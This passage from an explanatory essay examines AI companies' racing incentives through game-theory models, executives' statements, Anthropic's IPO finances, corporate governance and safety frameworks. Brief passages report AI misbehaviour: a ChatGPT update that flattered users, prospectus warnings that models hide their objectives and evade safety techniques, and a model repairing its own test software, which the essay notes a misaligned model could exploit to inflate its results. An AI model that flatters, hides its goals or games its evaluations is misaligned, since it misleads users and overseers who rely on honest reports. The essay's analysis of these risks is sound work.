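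Amodei and Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10% or more, so on fairly modest assumptions about how bad doom is, they should be willing to pause if their rivals do. But if their rivals build, they should build too. The essay assumes that only the winner's system can cause doom, so pausing alone achieves nothing, as in the 20% version of the example. The essay's author adds in the comments that if the loser's system could also cause doom, pausing would become the best choice against any rival once the risk was high enough. Another commenter notes that an executive who expects superintelligence to cure ageing in time to save his own life may value winning very highly, which raises the level of risk needed to justify pausing.

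### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real companies choose how much safety to give up, and they usually have more than one competitor. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple model of such a race. It has four main variables:

- **Number of teams (*n*).** They all compete to build the first powerful AI.
- **Capability (*c*).** Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters more than taking risks.
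- **Safety (*s*).** Each team chooses a level from 0, meaning no precautions, to 1, meaning complete safety.
- **Enmity (*e*).** At 0, a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds. At 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Each team's score is its capability, *c*, minus its level of precaution, *s*. The team with the highest score finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0.

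In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous. That matters only if it would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the team loses *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1.

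The *n* in this formula reflects the same problem as the two-company example. A team's caution protects the world only if that team wins. With five equal teams, each team's precautions have a four-in-five chance of making no difference, so each team has less reason to take them.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know only their own capability and when everyone knows everyone's. Setting *μ* at 1, their formulas give these chances of a disaster:

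| What teams know | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. If *μ* is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Using a different model, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly finds that dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts them towards speed.

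Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut its precautions. But partial secrecy isn't always safer than full openness. With enmity at 0.5, the risk is lower when every team knows all teams' capabilities than when each knows only its own.

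The percentages depend heavily on *μ*, which nobody has measured, so they are not forecasts. The model also reduces the race to a single choice, so no team can see a rival slow down and do the same.

### What would make cooperation easier?

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked how companies could escape a race like this. All three were at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, while continuing to compete on everything else. They identified five things that make a company more willing to cooperate, each of which corresponds to a change in the two-company example:

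| Factor | Change in the example |
|---|---|
| High trust | A company is more confident that its rival will slow down |
| Shared upside | Both companies get more than 5 when both slow down |
| Low exposure | A company that slows down alone gets more than 2 |
| Low advantage | A company that races alone gets less than 8 |
| Shared downside | Both companies do worse when both race |

Small changes in payoffs can matter a lot. Suppose some customers prefer the more careful company, so a lone racer earns 7 and its rival earns 3. With the original risks, the assurance game now starts when *L* is 20 instead of 30, and slowing down alone becomes worthwhile at 25 instead of 37.5. Liability for accidents or a fine for reckless development could have a similar effect. Drug companies also gain from being early, but they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is probably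 because regulators, courts and customers have made unsafe products too expensive.

They expected these pressures to be weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, much of the harm would fall on people who never bought it, and the damage could exceed what a company or its insurer could pay.

Repeated competition should make cooperation easier, since a company that breaks an understanding with its rivals can expect them to retaliate later. That threat works only if the companies expect to keep competing. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very rapid, the race may be more like a game played only once. Recursive self-improvement could therefore weaken cooperation when companies need it most.

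They also say that being first may not be so valuable. Latecomers can learn from the leader's research and wait to see what customers and regulators want. If a company that slowed down could catch up cheaply, it might keep 4 of the market instead of 2, and it would sacrifice much less by slowing down alone. But catching up cheaply seems doubtful if the leader can use its best model to build the next one sooner.

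### When companies can watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, published *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) less than two weeks after Amodei's September essay. They model companies that can respond to each other, to find out whether firms that care only about profit could pace themselves without government intervention.

At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's technology stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Once the technology passes that level, the danger can increase with the gap between them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's capability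 increases.

The result depends on what they call the effective hazard, which summarises the danger of racing as a single constant rate:

| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Only pacing |

These ranges closely resemble the ones in the two-company example. The lower boundary is where pacing together becomes as profitable as racing together. The upper boundary is higher because a firm that slows down alone also loses ground to its rival.

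One of their illustrations sets *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, between the two, so either outcome is possible. One firm starts slightly ahead. If it slows down and the other firm slows down too after catching up, both stay safe permanently. If the other firm keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a short period of safety. Its payoff is then 0.3396, instead of the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. That difference of only 1.5% is enough to make a profit-maximising firm race.

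In this model, the effect of slowing down also depends on which firm does it. The danger comes from the most capable technology, so restraint by the leader lowers the risk until its rival catches up, while restraint by the follower doesn't directly lower it. If American companies are two or three months apart, this suggests that a leader acting alone could delay the danger by about that long.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. But if safety research has already fallen too far behind, the leader keeps racing even when its rival would be willing to pace. It would give up too much growth by waiting, while the models it has already built would remain dangerous. So companies can't count on agreeing to slow down once the danger is obvious, because safety research may be too far behind by then.

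They also find that secrecy makes pacing harder, which seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*. The results differ because firms in the newer model can retaliate. In the older model, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by taking more risks. In the newer one, a firm can speed up when it sees its rival do so, and that prospect discourages cheating. But a firm that can hide its best AI system for long enough can build a lasting lead before anyone reacts. The newer result seems more relevant to companies that are trying to pace together, and it supports Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators.

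The model still leaves out a great deal. It has only two firms, and both know exactly how dangerous the technology is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of the race, also assumes two identical competitors, and both papers treat the speed of safety research as fixed. Real companies can spend more on safety, and they disagree strongly about the danger. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it would cost them profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

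### "If we stop, someone worse will build it"

Many people in the industry think that slowing down alone would make things worse, not just achieve nothing. In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts described the worry that if a safer company pauses, "our future might be in the hands of a more reckless lab". Amodei writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers".

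In the two-company example, this claim is about the risk when only the rival races. Suppose the rival is so careless that the risk would be 25% if it raced alone, compared with 20% if the careful company raced too. Slowing down would then leave the careful company worse off by 3 + 0.05*L*. The more it feared a disaster, the more it would want to race, so sincere fear could speed up the race.

The argument against slowing down alone depends on a rival building the same thing soon. This is plausible because the leading companies are close to one another, but slowing down could still delay the technology somewhat. Companies learn from the leader's research, and a rival might move more slowly with no leader to follow. The argument is weakest for a company that is well ahead, because its rivals would take the longest to catch up.

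The argument against stopping alone also assumes that the rival who takes the lead would be less careful. There is good reason to expect this, because the developers most likely to stop are those who take the danger most seriously. As The Next Web puts it, stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". But every company can believe it is the most careful, and at most one can be right. If a less careful company stopped, a more careful one might take its place. Coxon's complaint about "excessive paranoia" towards rivals suggests that companies' judgments of each other are not very reliable.

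A careful company that joins the race has to stay careful during it. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners", Coxon told Axios. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that takes more precautions than its rivals can win only if its advantage in skill outweighs the time those precautions take. A company that cuts its precautions to match a reckless rival may finish first, but it will have lost much of what made it preferable to that rival.

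A careful company's presence can also make its rival more dangerous. When all teams know each other's capability in that model, the leader's level of safety is its lead over the next team divided by enmity. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1, and one that is 0.5 ahead chooses 0.5. If the team behind it dropped out, the leader could be more careful. So a careful company that stops may leave the work to a less careful one, but it also reduces the pressure on that company. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Amodei's answer is the race to the top, in which a careful company makes its rivals more careful by competing with them.

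Even if all of this favours staying in the race, it doesn't justify going as fast as possible. A company that just wants to prevent a worse one from getting there first only needs to stay level with it. Moving further ahead makes sense on safety grounds only if the company plans to use its lead to work on safety later. Amodei seems to accept a version of this for countries. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as saying that the lead of US companies over Chinese projects limits how much democracies can slow down. That also means democracies could slow down by almost the whole of that lead.

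Coxon has another objection, which doesn't depend on who would win. According to The Next Web, he argued that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop something this dangerous. Fear of a worse rival is a reason for someone to act, but it doesn't give a company the right to accept a risk for everyone else. A company worried about a worse rival could make that case to the public or a legislature and ask them to decide. The leading companies have started to do this by calling for regulation, though they continue to build while they wait.

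### Does believing in the race create it?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people who fear dangerous AI often respond by trying to build a safer version first. She thought the obvious alternative, trying to prevent anyone from building the dangerous version, deserved at least some consideration.

Grace (2026) returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She admits that it sounds strange to deny there is an arms race when the companies are plainly racing and say so. But she argues that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly". People can compete fiercely to bring home a Trojan horse, so competing hard for a prize doesn't show that winning it would be good for them.

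The assurance game explains how such a race could sustain itself. When *L* is 35, each company races only because it expects the other to. Each then sees its rival racing, which seems to confirm that expectation. With the same market and technology, if both had expected restraint, both would have slowed down and each would have been better off by 6.3.

Askell and colleagues similarly warned that treating companies as if profit were their only motive "can be self-fulfilling", although they made that assumption in their own analysis because it is close to the worst case. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because a company that sees its rival trusting it less has a reason to trust that rival less.

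However, expectations can't explain the whole race. If *L* is below 30 in the original example, racing is the best choice even for a company that fully trusts its rival. A faster company does win customers and revenue, and there is real evidence that rivals are moving quickly. Grace's argument is therefore most persuasive if the companies are in an assurance game, and their leaders' statements about slowing down together give some idea of whether they are.

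### What the executives said at Davos

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so", he replied. He added that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as they approached artificial general intelligence, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.

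Hassabis also appeared on stage with Amodei, and said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get this right, but that it "would require some coordination". Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within a year or two, and said he would prefer the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. He answered that he couldn't, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling them chips, he said, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis", and he was very confident they could work it out. The World Economic Forum published a transcript.

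Near the end, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope for slower progress. One of the two men replied, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world." The Forum's automatically generated transcript attributes the reply to Hassabis, while Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* attributes it to Amodei.

Hassabis and Amodei described something closer to an assurance game than a prisoner's dilemma, because they said they would slow down if the others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would keep racing even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. Transformer nevertheless concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the same term in July. Martin uses it too, yet he says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without "some assurance" that the other won't take advantage of it.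 Companies in an assurance game mainly need good reasons to trust each other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs, for example by punishing whoever races.

The Davos statements are only moderate evidence for the more hopeful interpretation. Players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a pause by everyone to a race by everyone, so they too could say yes to Chang's question. A more revealing question for Hassabis would have been whether Google would stop if its rivals had already stopped and couldn't tell what it was doing. Even a company that intended to race would also have a reason to praise restraint, because in every version of the two-company example, a company gains when its rival slows down.

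Public statements can still help in an assurance game if they make companies more confident in each other. When *L* is 35, each company needs to be only 29% confident that the other will slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier*, which he said would help "establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Altman went a little further in September, saying that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

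But one unworried rival could keep a worried company racing. If *L* is 35 for one company and 20 for the other, the unworried company races whatever the other does. The worried one knows this, so it races too. Amodei and Hassabis may be right that they could work things out between themselves, but they also compete with Zuckerberg, who has rejected a coordinated slowdown.

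## How does money influence what AI companies do about safety?

The reward for racing was a single number in the two-company example, but in a real company it comes from several groups. Suppliers of computing power expect payment, customers can switch to a better model, investors want growth, and employees own shares whose value depends on all of this. Each group can make waiting expensive, though some also reward caution.

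These pressures are easiest to see at Anthropic, because it had to publish its accounts before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It priced the shares at $83 on November 18, 2026, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Nolan wrote in September that it was reportedly aiming for a valuation above $1 trillion.

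### The bill for computing power

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and infrastructure in 2025, but its revenue was only $4.6 billion. Its operating loss was $8.06 billion, according to *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026).

Anthropic's finances then improved quickly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, named for the form in which an American company describes itself to future shareholders, Mowshowitz (2026) puts revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it.

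Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than that, with computing commitments of about $750 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls, while customers can cut their use of Claude fairly quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could also default on others and lose access to the computers it runs on.

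Anthropic has agreed to buy computing power that would cost $75 billion a year if the commitments fell evenly over ten years. At its third-quarter rate, it earns about $67 billion a year, which also has to cover salaries and other expenses. Its cash, including the money from the listing, would cover little more than a quarter of the total commitments. It has to keep growing or raising money to pay for them.

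Anthropic can still afford a short delay. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. If it grew as fast in the fourth, and a six-week delay postponed all of that growth by six weeks, fourth-quarter revenue would be about $20.5 billion instead of $24.4 billion. The loss of $3.8 billion is about 3% of the cash Anthropic had before the listing. It is probably an overestimate, because the company can keep selling and improving its existing models during the delay.

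AI companies' financial commitments discourage a long slowdown much more than a short one, because the companies would have to keep paying their bills through several years without growth. This would be true even if a law stopped every company at once. A company that sincerely supports pacing therefore still has a financial reason to prefer a mild version of it.

### What does second place cost?

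Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) names SpaceX and Microsoft among the few customers it relies on. Losing one of them to a rival with a better model would hurt Anthropic's revenue.

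Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, partly because people disliked several versions of its Opus model while GPT-6 Astra impressed them. He also mentions customers' objections to Anthropic's data retention and a possible seasonal dip. Yet Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half in three months. In a market growing this fast, a company can apparently fall behind for a while and still do very well.

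That is only one quarter, and the companies may expect a much larger penalty later. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 as describing a business plan that depends on recursive self-improvement, and as warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it. If he is right, the process that Amodei wants a law to limit is also the one with the greatest commercial reward.

Mowshowitz also concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but would follow the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic went somewhat further with its 14-day wait and delayed training run. It announced both twelve days after pricing its shares, so going public has not ruled out small sacrifices.

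### Employees who own the company

Skilled researchers are scarce, and companies compete for them partly by offering shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on November 20, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Insiders hold billions of shares they cannot yet sell. An insider with 10,000 shares would have lost $232,000 on paper over that period, and would have good reason to care how investors react to the next announced delay.

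Shares can also keep employees quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the promise.

Employees can also overrule a board by threatening to leave. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he returned within five days. Many of them had money at stake, because a planned sale of employees' shares valued the company at about $86 billion. They may also have preferred Altman to the board, which had barely explained its decision.

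The pressure may ease once employees can sell their shares, since a rich researcher can afford to resign and speak freely. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, according to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026). These promises reduce what the founders personally gain from a higher share price, but a founder who expects the donated money to do a great deal of good still wants more of it.

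### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its October filing to risks. Mills found that this section runs to almost 70,000 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public. Along with the usual warnings about competition and regulation, Anthropic says that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic also says people inside the company share this concern.

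Other warnings concern its ability to supervise its own models:

- Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and does some of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that research or affect how Anthropic trains later models.
- Models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.
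- AI agents may work too quickly for human reviewers to keep up.
- Capabilities may advance faster than Anthropic can develop and test the matching safeguards.

Mills calls these the wildest risk factors in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger, because it mentions extinction only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both descriptions are fair, since the warnings are extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Hubinger wrote in September.

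The filing's length and tone reveal little about how frightened Anthropic's leaders are. Shareholders who lose money can sue a company that left out a risk, so its lawyers have good reason to include anything that might happen. The filing is more useful as a description of Anthropic's incentives, because in it the company acknowledges to its investors that they are paying for the best models and that safety work may not keep up.

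### Can a company legally put safety before profit?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company materially affects.

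Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives directors wide discretion over this balance. A court will normally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors could therefore delay a model for safety and lose billions of dollars in revenue, or release it and explain that its benefits to humanity outweigh the danger.

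Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $88.30 a share, the threshold is about 22,650 shares. Someone hurt by a model could still seek damages under ordinary law, but could not sue under this rule on the grounds that Anthropic had neglected humanity.

Directors of an ordinary company can also postpone a product if they judge that this serves the company in the long run, so the law doesn't force Google or Meta to release a model the day it is ready. The difference between an ordinary company and a public benefit corporation is clearest when somebody offers to buy the company. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. Directors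 of a public benefit corporation could have considered whether he was the right owner.

Anthropic has added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect three of the seven directors. Other shareholders elect three more, and the founders hold 50.1% of those votes. The trust nominates the seventh, but appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a committee the founders are expected to control. So if the founders wanted to press ahead and the trustees wanted to stop, the trustees could count on three votes and would need a fourth from a director acceptable to the founders. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

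This arrangement also prevents outside investors who dislike a delay from outvoting the founders. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes it harder for Anthropic to raise money and leaves its employees poorer. But Anthropic's leaders could resist that pressure, so it would be wrong for them to claim that shareholders would not let them slow down.

OpenAI's written rules are stricter. When the company reorganised in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the business and the right to appoint and remove all of the business's directors. To get approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI agreed that those directors would consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety and security questions. A committee of the foundation can also stop a release that OpenAI's risk limits would allow.

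The OpenAI foundation's power over the company matters only if people are willing to use it. At the reorganisation, nearly the same people sat on the foundation's board and the company's, so the foundation was largely supervising itself. The old nonprofit board had full legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he returned because employees and investors sided with him.

### Shorter tests and late reports

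In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers just days to check new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months to check GPT-4, and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

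Automation can shorten a test that repeats the same questions thousands of times, but it helps less when someone has to think of a new way to misuse the model. A week may be enough to confirm that a model lacks a known weakness, but not to discover the kind of problem that took two months to find in GPT-4.

Later that month, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI went ahead. A company that measures success by what users enjoy will have trouble noticing faults they like, such as flattery. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and wrote that launching it had been "the wrong call".

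Companies usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, when they release a major model. TechCrunch covered three releases in 2025 that came without one:

| Release | When the report appeared | The company's side |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March | About three weeks later | Google called the first release experimental and said it had tested the model |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April | OpenAI published no separate report | OpenAI said the model was not at the frontier |
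| xAI's Grok 4, July | About six weeks later | An xAI adviser said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |

OpenAI's explanation is the most reasonable of the three, since the company was already selling more capable models. Google's is weaker, because people could use the model for the same harmful purposes whatever Google called it. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's launch "reckless". Without a report, outsiders can't tell whether a company skipped the tests.

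In the clearest example from 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its February system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to repair the software that was testing it. A misaligned model could have used that work to improve its own results. Anthropic did not think this had created a significant risk, but it advised its teams to consider how far to trust models with such work while schedules remained tight.

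In all of these cases, the release date was harder to change than the safety work. None of them proves that a company knowingly released a dangerous model to make money.

### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but he thinks the race to the top strongly counteracts it. He mainly points to job candidates who tell rival companies why they chose Anthropic, though he has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. He thinks people underestimate this influence because it is decentralised, like Adam Smith's invisible hand. Other companies can also copy Anthropic's safety techniques once it has published them.

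He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI, though he admits to "a real tension". A company has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but "being ahead also accelerates the field".

Whether a careful company reduces the total risk by joining the industry depends on how much safer its example makes each generation of models and how much the extra competition speeds up development. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation carries a 6% chance of disaster and the industry builds three generations in two years. The total risk over those two years is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%. If the careful company's example cuts the risk to 4% per generation, but the extra competition leads the industry to build four generations in the same time, the total falls to about 15%. If the industry builds five, the total is about 18%, which is higher than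 it would have been without the careful company.

Rivals have copied some of what Anthropic does. In September 2023 it published a policy setting out the safeguards that different dangerous AI abilities would require, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months. In September 2026 Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman said the same day that OpenAI would too. Both examples fit the theory, but governments were also asking for such policies in 2023, and the attack on Hugging Face had put OpenAI under pressure by 2026.

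Better evidence would separate Anthropic's influence from events that affected everyone:

- **Recruits.** Companies would adopt the practices that candidates mention when they decline an offer, and would be slower to adopt equally useful ones that nobody mentions.
- **Customers.** Some would stay with the more careful company, or pay it more, even when a rival's model was better.
- **Costly practices.** Rivals would copy measures that lose them time or revenue, as well as cheap ones such as publishing a policy.

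The last of these would persuade a sceptic most. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research is a useful test, because it delays the company's own work and no law requires it. If OpenAI and Google adopt similar waits without a law, Amodei's case will be much stronger. The missing reports of 2025 count somewhat against him, since publishing one was easy and already customary. But xAI did publish its report after researchers at rival companies complained, so public criticism may have had some effect, though only after the release.

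Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for its mission. In one well-documented case, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the models, and the Department of War then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic has fought this in court with mixed results, and warns in its filing that the dispute may lead other customers to delay or cancel purchases, according to Nolan. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, and it also shows that restraint can lose a company customers as well as attract them.

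### When caution pays, and when it doesn't

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to be careful. A bank doesn't want an assistant that leaks its clients' records, and Anthropic tries to attract business customers partly by stressing safety. Courts can award damages to people hurt by a product. Gadinis expects the stock listing to help a little, because investors will ask more questions and the company will want to answer them.

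Financial incentives for safety weaken when competitors offer fewer restrictions. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that companies may rethink their guardrails as they face more competition, including from open Chinese models that will answer almost anything. Customers who want a reliable product usually want safeguards too, but those who want help with something dangerous do not.

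Reputation has another weakness as an incentive for safety, because AI companies share part of it. Anthropic warns investors that a serious incident at any frontier company could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. Careful companies would then bear some of the damage from a careless company's accident, which gives them a commercial reason to want rules for their rivals.

Most of the cost of an AI disaster would be an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage and a delay would reduce its probability by one percentage point. The delay is worth $100 billion to the world. A company worth $1.5 trillion can lose no more than that, so the delay is worth at most $15 billion to its shareholders. A company that cares only about profit will wait if the delay costs it $10 billion but not if it costs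 $30 billion, even though the world would gain more than three times that amount.

The legal scholar Steven Shavell called this weakness in liability the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. The problem is worse for small companies. A start-up worth $1 billion would gain at most $10 million from the same delay, so liability would give it very little reason to wait.

Insurance sometimes makes companies more careful, because insurers, who have to pay for accidents, charge careless customers more or refuse to cover them. Anthropic says that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurance premiums therefore won't give the company a reason to reduce the risk of the disasters that worry its own researchers most.

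## Have companies kept their own promises to hold back?

OpenAI made the most far-reaching promise to hold back in its 2018 charter. It feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence would become a race with no time for safety, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building it first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

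This was a promise of what *Racing to the Precipice* calls low enmity. A company that would be content to see a careful rival win has less reason to cut its own precautions when it falls behind.

OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the conditions. In January 2026 Amodei expected AI to surpass people at everything within a year or two, so the clause would seem to apply if OpenAI believed him and thought Anthropic was careful. But the charter names no outside judge, and OpenAI could doubt the forecast or Anthropic's values. It could also believe it was just as close itself, which is nearly always arguable when companies are two or three months apart.

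OpenAI probably came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when its directors discussed a merger with Anthropic after firing Altman. They held the talks because of the crisis at OpenAI, not because of Anthropic's progress, and no merger followed.

### How a safety framework works

Later promises are more specific. In a safety framework, a company commits itself to a procedure:

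1. It lists abilities that could cause catastrophic harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. It sets a threshold for each ability.
3. It tests its models to see whether they have reached a threshold or are close to it.
4. It decides which safeguards a model past the threshold needs, both against misuse and against theft of the weights.
5. If the safeguards are not ready, it holds the model back.

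OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two thresholds for each ability, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing the model. At "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is the most relevant to pacing. A model reaches it if it does research at a superhuman level, or if for several months in a row it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024. The company promised to halt development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

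Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, made a similar promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below their own thresholds.

The frameworks have changed how companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with extra protection against biological misuse because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI did much the same with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies acted before they were certain, as a cautious reading of their policies required.

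But Anthropic writes these rules as well as having to follow them. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before the launch of Opus 4 and narrowed the security standard that Anthropic would soon need to meet. The standard no longer required protection against some of the company's more sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, since insiders with wide access are very hard to stop. Still, the timing makes it hard to tell whether the company met its standard or changed it to avoid falling short.

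### What if a rival doesn't match the safeguards?

All three leading developers have written policies that let them relax if competitors are less careful. The conditions differ a good deal:

| Policy | When the company may relax | What it still owes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It has confirmed that a rival built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival |
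| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Nothing specific |
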